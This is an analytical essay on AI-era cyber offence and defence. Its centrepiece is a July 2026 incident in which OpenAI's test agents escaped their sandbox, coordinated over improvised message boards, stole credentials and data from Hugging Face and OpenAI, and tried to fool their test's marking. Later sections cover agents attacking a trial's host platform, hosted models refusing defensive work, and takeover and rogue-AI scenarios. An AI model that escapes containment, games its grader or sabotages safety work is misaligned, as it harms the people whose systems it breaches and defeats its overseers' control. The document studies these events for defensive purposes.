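Taking a service down is technically quick, too. The time goes into deciding whether stopping the attack is worth stopping the business. An AI can estimate the loss, but it can't make a sales director willing to accept it. Organisations can save time by settling such arguments in advance. *Agentic Attacks Arrived Over a Year Ago. Your Remediation Hasn't Caught Up* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one hospital cut its average time for fixing security weaknesses to 0.87 hours, or about 52 minutes, where approving changes alone used to take days. The article promotes the software involved, and the hospital fixed these weaknesses before anyone exploited them.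 That average is excellent for preventive work, but it would be too slow against an intruder who needs only 29 minutes.

The step AI can shorten least is getting consent from another organisation. In the Saturday story, only the firm that owns the rented servers can switch off the intruder's copies, and that firm has its own queue of requests, lawyers and night shift. If the two firms haven't agreed on a procedure beforehand, a faster AI at the firm asking for help gets the request sent sooner but doesn't shorten the wait for an answer.

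Defenders may need another organisation's cooperation even to use AI. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recounts that when Hugging Face's responders asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack commands from the July break-in, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

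## A test case: OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face, July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they escaped the test environment and reached the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they were inside Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers.

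Hugging Face had to defend itself against intruders it couldn't identify, and OpenAI had to defend itself against its own agents, which were attacking its internal systems as well as Hugging Face. Both companies had AI to help them, and both later published records with enough timing detail to show where the delays occurred.

### Fifty-eight hours at Hugging Face

The table starts with the agents' first success against a Hugging Face production machine. Times are in UTC. A cluster is a group of machines that one system manages.

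| Time | Hours since first access | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | 0 | Made a production machine reveal internal data |
| 05:04 | 0.4 | Shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another |
| 16:07 | 11.5 | Ran their first command on a production machine |
| 22:43 | 18.1 | Gained administrator rights over several clusters |
| Sunday 12 July, 17:28 | 36.8 | Copied a large private dataset to OpenAI's test environment |
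| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | 44.2 | Downloaded private source code |
| 14:14 | 57.6 | Last recorded action |

Most of these times come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The times for the administrator rights and the last action come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the technology company noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The last action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access, so the company's response time was about 58 hours.

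Those hours are harder to divide into detection, assessment, decision and execution, because neither the company's disclosure of 16 July nor the detailed summaries of its timeline include the time of the first alert. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, places the detection and the response "earlier this week", so people probably began to respond on Monday 13 July, the day the agents lost access. If so, most of the 58 hours passed before people were involved, and containment followed within hours.

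Hugging Face's software had detected something earlier. The company uses a language model for triage, which means separating real threats from everyday noise in the signals from its security tools. Hugging Face says this system exposed the attack by finding connections between separate signals. But the system didn't raise the alert's severity, so it didn't page the staff on call.

Two readings of the timeline differ on how much Hugging Face's AI achieved. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, argues that the system detected the attack by combining the signals into a coherent picture, and that only the escalation to a person failed. noze concludes that the signals were never combined into such a picture while the attack was running. If Hatagale is right, a better paging rule could have fixed the problem. If noze is right, Hugging Face needed better detection. The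 company's own account fits Hatagale's version better, but it doesn't give the time of the alert, so it can't settle the matter. The company later introduced faster paging, which addresses escalation.

A response at human speed might have been fast enough. In the earlier worked example, a company where people do everything needs 130 minutes to respond. If Hugging Face's staff had started when the agents ran their first command, at 16:07 on Saturday, and taken that long, they would have finished at 18:17, more than four hours before the agents gained administrator rights and 30 hours before the agents took the source code. Even a response five times as slow would have saved the source code.

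The real response would probably have been slower than the example. The agents had shared working credentials 26 minutes after their first access. By Saturday evening they had also built footholds on eleven machines that restarted themselves, and they could switch between many public websites to pass on commands, so blocking one site achieved little. Still, Hugging Face had far more time to respond than the 29 minutes an average criminal breakout takes. It lost most of that time because nobody was looking, which would have helped a human intruder too.

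### How large and how fast the attack was

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, starting with their preparations on other organisations' computers. According to noze, 3,779 took place on Thursday, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday.

Even on Saturday, the attackers together averaged only one action every 11 seconds. A dozen people at keyboards could match that for an hour, but hardly for a whole weekend. The attackers' speed came mainly from many copies working without breaks, and much less from any one agent thinking quickly.

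OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examine the records on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log come to only about 25 for each of those 700 agents, so the log probably holds a fraction of what they did.

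The number of agents made the attack harder to recognise. In extracts that skybrian collected in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes the weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable person could have found. But the agents tried so many paths that the one that worked was hidden among thousands of failures, each producing only a faint signal. A defender who waits for one clear sign of intrusion may never get it. AI triage suits this problem because it can compare thousands of faint signals, which a person can't do.

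### AI in the investigation

Once people were responding, they had to find out what OpenAI's agents had taken. Hugging Face says its own analysis agents went through the whole log within hours. They rebuilt the order of events, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from false trails.

The list of credentials mattered most for containment, because the agents could use any stolen password the staff missed to get back in. The agents had scrambled much of the data they moved. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and the investigators found the rest after recovering the key to unscramble the data. Without the key, the company would have replaced only some of the passwords and believed it was finished.

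Hugging Face wrote that this work let it "match the adversary's speed", which is true of the analysis but not of the defence as a whole. The log runs up to the agents' last action, so the full reconstruction can only have been finished after the attack was over. While stopping the intrusion, the investigators retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base, according to the company's summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They had some luck here, since an attacker who wiped that machine would have left much less for any AI to read.

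The METR and Redwood researchers had a similar experience with AI analysis. They had six days to review some 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to do it. Wijk and colleagues judge that the work would have been impossible in that time without AI. But their analysis agents made errors the researchers didn't catch for some time, and often buried the most important findings. The researchers are less sure of their conclusions than they would be for a simpler incident they could check by hand.

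An investigator writing up an attack afterwards can tolerate some errors. Errors do more harm during an attack, when a wrong answer might lead a company to shut down healthy machines or leave an infected one running.

### When hosted models refused to help

Safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Fable, models that run on a provider's servers rather than the customer's, blocked much of Hugging Face's analysis. Hugging Face said the models "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

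The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. It did the work on Hugging Face's own systems, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left them. The attacking agents, meanwhile, were running without many of the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get.

It isn't known how long the refusals delayed the analysis. They probably made little difference to the damage, since most of it happened before anyone had started the analysis. In a faster attack, though, a company that first has to find, install and test a new model could lose the hours that AI was supposed to save.

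The refusals weaken the premise that defenders will have AI as capable as the attacker's, because a capable model doesn't help defenders if it refuses the work. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. It doesn't want providers to drop their safeguards, which also stop real attackers from using the same models. Smaller organisations may find the advice hard to follow, because a capable model needs expensive hardware and someone who knows how to run it.

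### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI had better chances to stop the agents than Hugging Face did, because it owned the machines they ran on. It also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and three alerts followed.

The first came on Saturday 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A monitoring tool detected scanning on OpenAI's research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory, a shared tool meant to supply them with software packages, to leave one another messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

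Detection and assessment had both worked, but the decision failed, so a faster detector wouldn't have changed the advice. The decision was harder to get right at the time than it looks now. The agents were taking a hacking test, so behaviour that would look alarming elsewhere may have looked normal, and stopping a run over a false alarm wastes expensive work. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

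The second alert, on Sunday 5 July, came after the agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it broke down. This time responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took Artifactory offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the software and closed the hole. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and its security tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

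The response on 5 July was reasonably quick and stopped one attack, but it closed only one route. The agents still had a reason to look for others, and the company then restored the conditions for the next attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An agent stuck on one would keep looking for another way to pass. OpenAI's leaders in charge of incident response also didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had come across a message board eight days earlier.

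The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, which is five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out, but agents were still attacking OpenAI. OpenAI's record of that day shows what they did while people were responding:

- 14:43: They used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.
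- 15:59: They took full control of an underlying machine.
- 16:48: They created an administrator account for themselves.
- 17:34: They solved the hacking task they had been working on.
- 17:37: Responders began to stop the runs.

Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the agents. The invented company that needs 130 minutes would have acted 30 minutes before the agents read the secrets. Responders here investigated the alert that day, unlike those at Hugging Face, but the agents gained much of their power during the response. This is the incident's clearest example of attackers finishing their steps before the defender could act.

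Shutting everything down took much longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 file stores that the agents used for messages. OpenAI then blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of experimental models most involved, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use.

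OpenAI now runs software that reads its models' written reasoning during tests and pages staff about serious problems. The company reports that it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it made the comparison. The people who received the alert of 27 June also let the run continue. An earlier page would have helped only if somebody had been ready to act on it, which is presumably why OpenAI has also changed its rules and tools for stopping runs.

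### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 on Sunday 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended the agents' runs, because the agents hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. It is unclear what that process was. It can't have been a response to the break-in, since OpenAI didn't suspect that its agents were involved until 20 July, and its list of key events has no entry for that hour.

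The remaining agents copied the large private dataset and the source code, and collected credentials from production machines in four regions. About 5,000 of the 17,600 recorded actions took place on Sunday and Monday. But activity on the message board had fallen sharply, partly because the break-in had not helped the agents with their test.

Hugging Face removed the rest on Monday. It cancelled the stolen credentials, cut off network access and got the cloud company Modal to shut down the outside machine the agents were using as a base. The agents noticed only that things had stopped working. One assumed the errors came from an overloaded service and decided to wait, and another posted on the message board that a stolen credential was no longer valid.

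Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but the attacker was already weakened by then. Nobody knows whether the same steps would have worked on Saturday evening, when hundreds more agents were active and coordinators could send them to look for new ways in. Nor can anyone estimate from the records how much further the attack would have gone if those runs had continued.

Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but only OpenAI could stop them at the source, because they ran on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an intruder had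 used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own agents (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*). By then, a week had passed since the agents' last action at Hugging Face.

### What the agents wanted

The agents were misaligned in the sense used here, but they were only trying to get a good mark. The METR and Redwood researchers, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it, whereas Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the solutions to the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the marking system to check how they had got them. OpenAI's system didn't check this, so the agents could have got full marks without breaking into anything.

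Schneier, a security expert, compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988 and crippled many of the computers connected to it. The agents did less damage than they could have. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to security tests. A Hugging Face engineer told Forlini that when the agents tried destructive commands on the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that simulates a command without carrying it out.

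An AI that wanted to do harm would have given the defenders much less time. It could have started deleting systems on Saturday night, as soon as it had administrator rights, instead of spending another day and a half looking through files. It might also have been harder to notice, since an AI planning a takeover would have good reason to avoid detection. The agents did scramble their data, but OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic marking. Their activity was so heavy that it broke the software they depended on, which led to the alert of 5 July.

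This case can't show whether AI restored parity, because nobody has run the same attack at human speed for comparison. Human intruders might have taken weeks to find the same path, and still been looking for it when staff returned to work on a Monday. Or they might also have got in on a Saturday and found nobody on duty.

Hatagale suggests a partial substitute. Hugging Face's record is detailed enough for other companies to replay the agents' actions against their own security software and note at which action, if any, the alarm goes off. They could also replay the actions at different speeds to see how much speed affects detection. But a replay can't adapt to a defender's response, whereas the agents repeatedly changed their plans when they were blocked.

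## Whether the defender's AI is as capable as the attacker's

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included models that OpenAI was still testing. Hugging Face investigated with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, after hosted models had refused much of the work. A defender in that position could lose because the attacker's AI is better. It could also lose to an AI no better than its own, if breaking into a network is easier than protecting one. Contests between AI systems of similar quality can help show how much of the problem would remain if defenders' AI caught up.

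### The price of a repair in 2016

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first big contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, years before ChatGPT. Seven computer systems attacked one another and defended themselves for a day without human help, competing for nearly $4 million in prizes. A system called Mayhem won, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

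Every system ran copies of the same programs, which contained hidden flaws. It could attack its rivals' copies and replace its own with repaired ones. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they scored each program in each of the 96 rounds:

score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program stopped working properly or slowed down. The security score was 2, or 1 if any rival broke in. The evaluation score rose from 1 to 2 as the system broke into more of its six rivals.

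When a system replaced a program, it scored zero for that program in that round, because the designers wanted to imitate the harm downtime does in practice. Suppose a program has N rounds left, and rivals break into the unrepaired version with probability p in each round. Leaving it alone scores 2 − p points a round on average, or N(2 − p) in total. A perfect repair scores nothing in the first round and 2 points in each of the others, or 2(N − 1) in total. The repair is therefore worth making only if p is greater than 2/N. With 20 rounds left, p has to be above 10 per cent, and higher still if the repair slows the program down.

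Most of the systems seem to have made too many repairs, or bad ones. *the only winning move* (2016), a reanalysis of the published scores, estimates that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and a prize of $750,000, ahead of five of the seven real systems. The estimate may be somewhat high, because some attacks that failed against repaired programs might have worked on unrepaired ones.

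Mayhem won even though it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because its data arrived too late. It came first for availability but only sixth of seven for both attack and defence. TechBeacon reported that Mayhem was the only system built to weigh the risk of a repair against the loss of performance, while a rival called Rubeus fell to fourth because a repair had damaged performance. Price and colleagues describe one team that put endless loops into its attacks to slow its rivals' programs.

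The systems of 2016 found so few of one another's flaws that most repairs weren't worthwhile. Better attackers find more flaws, so under the same rules a defender would have more reason to make repairs today.

### Finding and fixing flaws in 2025

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, had no attackers. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched real open-source software for planted flaws and wrote patches for them. They ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $50,000 to spend on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that a patch earned up to 6 points and an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to 2. The organisers weighted the scores by how much work each result would save a developer.

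Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. DARPA reported that the share of planted flaws found had risen from 37 to 86 per cent in a year, and that the average cost was $152 per task. Kathleen Fisher said on a DARPA podcast that a patch took about 45 minutes on average.

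Those are good results for removing weaknesses before an attack. They provide no evidence about whether a defender would beat an active attacker, because the flaws didn't change and nobody was trying to exploit them while the systems worked.

The contest's results also depended on reliability. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether a team's system kept running. Two strong rivals stalled partway through, probably because one of the programs, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. A company that relies on AI for overnight defense needs it to keep running when a disk fills up, as well as to analyze a stolen login.

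### Twenty-three matches at equal skill

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) again tested attack and defence together, this time with language models. The study came from several universities and Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes the agent software the study tested.

Each of the 23 matches lasted 15 minutes. Two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its rival's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine from the start, while the attacking agent knew only the address of its target. With two teams in every match, there were 46 results:

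| What counts as success | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixes at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixes a flaw and keeps services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender does both, and no intruder gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

If fixing one flaw counts as a successful defence, defenders did better than attackers, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the two sides were equal. But 14 of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw also lost some uptime, which is enough of them to erase the lead. Under either of the stricter definitions of success, the difference between attack and defence is too small to distinguish from chance.

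Balassone and colleagues treat this as evidence against the common claim that AI favours attackers. The evidence is weak, because 46 results are too few to show that the two sides are equal. The definitions also don't match what a company would care about. A defender who fixes one flaw and leaves another open hasn't protected anything. On the other hand, attackers got into only 13 machines. Most of the other 33 don't count as a complete defence, because their defenders fixed nothing or interrupted a service, but a company would still benefit from an attack failing, whether or not its AI was the reason.

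Scoring also affected the matches. Twelve of the 23 ended in draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from capturing a flag, a hidden file that proves an intruder reached it. The other eight were decided by which side had kept its services running. A 15-minute match also gives attackers little time to explore, and Sonnet 4 is much weaker than the models of late 2026.

### Defenders that respond during an attack

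Alias Robotics followed with a more realistic trial in April 2026, this time with CYBER RANGES, a company that builds practice networks for armies and governments. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attack several networks, first with no defender and then with an AI defender.

On two simple test networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30, the undefended attacker captured all 6 flags in the first and 20 of 30 in the second within an hour. A single defending agent on one important machine hardly helped, as the attacker still captured 4 of 6 flags in the first network and between 18 and 21 of 30 in the second, depending on where the defender was placed. When each machine had its own defending agent, or one agent controlled them all, the attacker captured no flags. The paper's headline figure, that defenders cut the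 attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent, excludes the results for a single agent on one machine.

The trial counted only flags, and by that measure the defenders won completely. But on the larger network they did so by setting every machine's firewall to refuse all connections, which made every server unreachable. An online shop that did this could not serve its customers. The trial had no penalty for it, whereas the 2016 rules would have given the defenders a score of zero.

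CYBER RANGES supplied two more realistic networks, of about 20 and 15 machines. The defender started half an hour before the attacker and had a map of the network and all the administrator passwords. In the network that imitated a technology company, the attacker gained control of 11 machines in 4 hours and 11 minutes when there was no defender. Against a defender using the same model, it gained control of only 6 machines and needed 12 hours and 9 minutes, but it still took over every user account.

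The defender lost because of an oversight that a tired human might also have made. It changed all the users' passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. That system had recorded the defender's commands, including the new passwords, and the attacker read them there.

Even so, the delay could matter a great deal. In the Saturday break-in, the intruder arrived at two and the engineer opened a laptop at nine. An attack that takes just over four hours would have finished by quarter past six, but one that takes twelve would still have had five hours left at nine, when a person could have stepped in.

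The defender won on the other network, which imitated a hospital group and a government agency. It noticed the attacker after 32 minutes, blocked it 16 minutes later and lost none of the 15 machines in almost seven hours. But the network was hard to attack anyway, which makes the win less impressive. With no defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take it over, and had captured only three machines in the first four-hour session. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran each of these contests only once with each defending model.

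Alias Robotics has since tried the approach on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that an AI defender contained attacks that completely took over the same robots when they were undefended.

These trials suggest that an equally capable defender can do well if it knows its network and starts first. They don't establish that it can do so while keeping the business open, as the company in the Saturday story would need to.

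### What a weaker model can still do

The April trial also tested a defender with worse AI than the attacker's. Alias Robotics makes a small model, alias2-mini, that a company can run on its own hardware. As an attacker, it captured no flags on eight test networks where Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164.

As a defender, it did exactly as well as Opus 4.6 on the two simple networks when it covered every machine. It was often faster, finishing its first round of work in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus. Closing unused connections and restricting logins is routine work, so a model that already knows how to do it gains little from being more capable.

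At the imitation technology company, however, the attacker took control of 11 machines when alias2-mini was defending, as many as when nobody was. alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus had needed about two hours, but it changed none of the users' passwords and left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. After four hours, it switched off password logins on its own machine without first setting up another way in, and locked itself out for the rest of the contest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had written the defender's instructions for Opus and didn't adapt them for alias2-mini, so a better-prepared small model might have done better.

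A gap in capability therefore seems to matter less for preparation than for decisions during an attack. Organisations that depend on open-weight models can still close many weaknesses without the best AI on the market. GLM-5.2 was also good enough to reconstruct the July attack for Hugging Face. Neither case shows that such a model could outthink a stronger attacker that changes its plan every time the defender blocks it.

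### How much a six-month lag matters

In a takeover, the gap that matters is between the strongest misaligned AI and the strongest loyal one. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag would probably be fatal for the defenders, because the stronger AI might find a strategy they hadn't considered or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself.

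But Kokotajlo doesn't expect a loyal AI to be that close. Companies have to spend time and money to make an AI trustworthy, which researchers call the alignment tax, and he expects this to set them back by more than three months. A company could therefore start level with its rivals and end up with a loyal AI that is too far behind to protect anyone.

Davidson finds a six-month delay tolerable because a takeover and the physical defences against it would both take years. Suppose the attacker's robot factories and the defender's air filters and sensors each take three years to build. A defender who starts six months late will have finished five-sixths of the work when the factories are ready. But if the attack is a break-in that takes one day, a defender who needs another six months will have no defences in place when it happens.

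Davidson's argument is convincing for defences that help in proportion to how much of them has been built. If five-sixths of public buildings have air filters, most people in those buildings breathe cleaner air. The argument is less convincing against what worries Kokotajlo most, a strategy nobody prepared for, because air filters don't help against an attack that doesn't travel through the air, however many are installed. Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because six months means a much larger difference in capability once progress speeds up.

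The two also disagreed about whether the leading AI would help build the defences in the meantime. Kokotajlo suggested that a misaligned AI could run many showy safety projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Davidson proposed asking human experts to independently list the 50 most promising defences. If the AI's list missed an excellent idea, its developers would have reason to suspect it and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that such evidence would persuade enough people, because an AI that behaves oddly is hard to tell from one that has other priorities. He granted that it would be different if the whole company wanted these defences and distrusted the AI.

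Davidson and Kokotajlo draw different policy conclusions. Davidson thinks slow construction makes it valuable for even one company to solve alignment, and is a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project. Kokotajlo thinks attack generally beats defence with advanced AI, and wants countries to regulate its development together.

### Unreleased models and early access

The gap between public models can understate the gap a defender faces, because developers use and test new models before customers can defend themselves with them. Hugging Face was in this position in July. Its disadvantage was the gap between GLM-5.2 and whatever OpenAI was testing that week, no matter how close GLM-5.2 was to the best model on the market.

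Developers could shrink this gap by giving security teams or governments access to a new model before its release. A month of early access would put defenders a month ahead of criminals who have to wait for the public version. In the imitation hospital network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues considered the defender's half-hour head start critical, because its firewall rules were ready before the attacker's first scan. But a month helps only defenders who can fix flaws in that time, and many already have a backlog of known flaws.

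Early access helps much less against a misaligned AI that attacks from inside the laboratory. Such an AI doesn't have to wait for the release date, and its first target is probably the developer's network. Outside defenders would need access as soon as the developer began using the model internally, which is also when the developer knows least about whether it is trustworthy.

The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge are instead publishing all seven finalists' systems, as Zhang and colleagues note. Small organisations that couldn't have built such systems can use them to find and fix flaws. But attackers can also download them and use only the parts that find flaws.

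### RAND's assessment of AI hunters

If a misaligned AI has already escaped and copied itself around the world, protecting one network at a time may not be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered whether other AIs could go after the rogue one. The paper assumes an extreme case in which the rogue AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and the US government.

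Defenders could release what someone at RAND named "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power. These programs could leave a rogue AI with too little computing power to run, without having to find it. To survive, they would have to rewrite themselves faster than the AI could learn to remove them. People would also want a way to switch the programs off afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it first.

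The other possibility is a hunter/killer AI, which searches for copies of the rogue AI and deletes them. Vermeer says the hunter must break into computers and stay there, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control or reliably share human aims. The first requirement should be feasible, because in this scenario somebody has already built an AI that can do it. The other two may be incompatible, because a hunter with tight limits on its actions could lose to a rogue AI that has none, and a hunter with as much independence as the rogue AI might go rogue itself.

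This problem occurred on a small scale in the April trial. When defenders blocked the attacking agents, some began to attack the platform that hosted the exercise, and the researchers had to add explicit limits to the agents' instructions. A hunter that met resistance on one computer might likewise move on to systems its operators never meant it to touch.

Vermeer sees computing power as one important advantage for the hunter. Governments could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI may have to gather computing power from hacked devices. If more computing power reliably makes an AI more capable, that might make up for the limits people place on the hunter. The advantage would be much smaller against an AI that still runs on its developer's machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

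Even so, Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the two alternatives in the paper. One is to shut down the internet, which has too many separate routes for anyone to cut them all. The other is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. AI tools remain speculative, though, and Vermeer doesn't expect any of the three options to be reliable. Vermeer instead gives priority to preventing such an escape and agreeing on a response with other countries before one happens.

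## Covering every way in

One defending agent in the April trial lost its network because it missed a single default password. A defender's attack surface is every point where an attacker could get in or do harm, and its coverage is the share of those points that it has secured or can monitor and defend. Although that agent's coverage was high, one missed point was enough for the attacker to take the network.

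### A thousand entry points

Suppose a company has 1,000 entry points, such as servers, accounts and web forms, and each is secure with a probability of 0.999. The chance that all of them are secure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the company probably has at least one way in. If each entry point were a tenth as likely to be insecure, the chance that all are secure would rise to 90 per cent. If the company instead had 10,000 entry points, each still secure with a probability of 0.999, the chance would fall to about 1 in 22,000.

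An average can also hide a few weak entry points. Suppose 990 entry points each have a 0.9999 probability of being secure, while ten neglected ones each have a probability of only 0.9. The chance that all 1,000 are secure is then 32 per cent, and bringing those ten up to the standard of the rest would raise it to 90 per cent. The attacker's AI will be looking for those ten. A defending AI that finds them by listing every server and account each night may therefore do more good than one that makes well-kept servers slightly safer.

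Once an attacker is inside, the defender starts to gain the advantage, because each further step is another chance to detect the attack. An attacker who needs ten steps, each with a 20 per cent chance of detection, gets through unseen only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated attack, the chance falls to 0.08 per cent. But an AI can try again with little effort, and in twenty independent tries at the ten-step attack, it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through unseen at least once.

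However, the defender detects about eight of those tries, on average, before one gets through, so the 90 per cent applies to a defender who learns nothing from them. A company that closes a route each time it catches someone using it has much better odds.

All these figures assume that the events are independent, and they often aren't. Monitoring software may recognise an attacker's method at every step or at none. If it has a 20 per cent chance of recognising the method at all, the ten-step attack gets through 80 per cent of the time instead of 11. But if twenty agents all use the same method, their twenty tries are no more likely to succeed than one. Agents that share information do better than either calculation suggests. The ones that attacked Hugging Face shared stolen credentials on a message board.

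Entry points can also fail together. If all 1,000 run the same program and a flaw in that program is the only danger, the chance that none is open rises from 37 per cent to 99.9 per cent, but in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases all 1,000 are open at once. That might be a good trade-off for one company, but it's a worse one for a country whose hospitals, banks and ministries all run the same program.

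### Garfinkel and Dafoe on rising effort

AI lets both attackers and defenders search much harder for weaknesses than before. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that extra effort on both sides tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of computer security starts with a program that contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defenders find D, also at random. A flaw that the defenders have found is no longer any use to the attacker, who is left on average with

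usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

as long as neither side has found everything. With 100 flaws and equal effort, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

If software has 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the defenders will typically find only one of the ten the attacker found. For this reason, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that looking for flaws hardly protects anyone. When each side finds 90, the defenders will find about nine-tenths of the flaws the attacker found. The danger is greatest between these two cases, so steadily better tools won't necessarily make software steadily safer.

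In the last row, the defenders have run out of flaws to fix, and extra effort gains the attacker nothing. This result depends on the assumption that nobody adds new flaws, whereas real programmers add them with every release. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a more realistic condition, which is that defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems, and do so faster than new ones appear. Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers eventually, which amounts to predicting that they will meet this condition. But finding most flaws may not be enough against a misaligned AI that needs only one way in, because defenders who find 99% of 100 flaws still leave one on average.

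The model also assumes that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to the flaws the other finds. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defenders. If equal tools find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has none left to exploit at any level of effort. An attacker with better AI than anyone else would lose much less to this overlap, because the defenders' tools would miss the extra flaws it finds.

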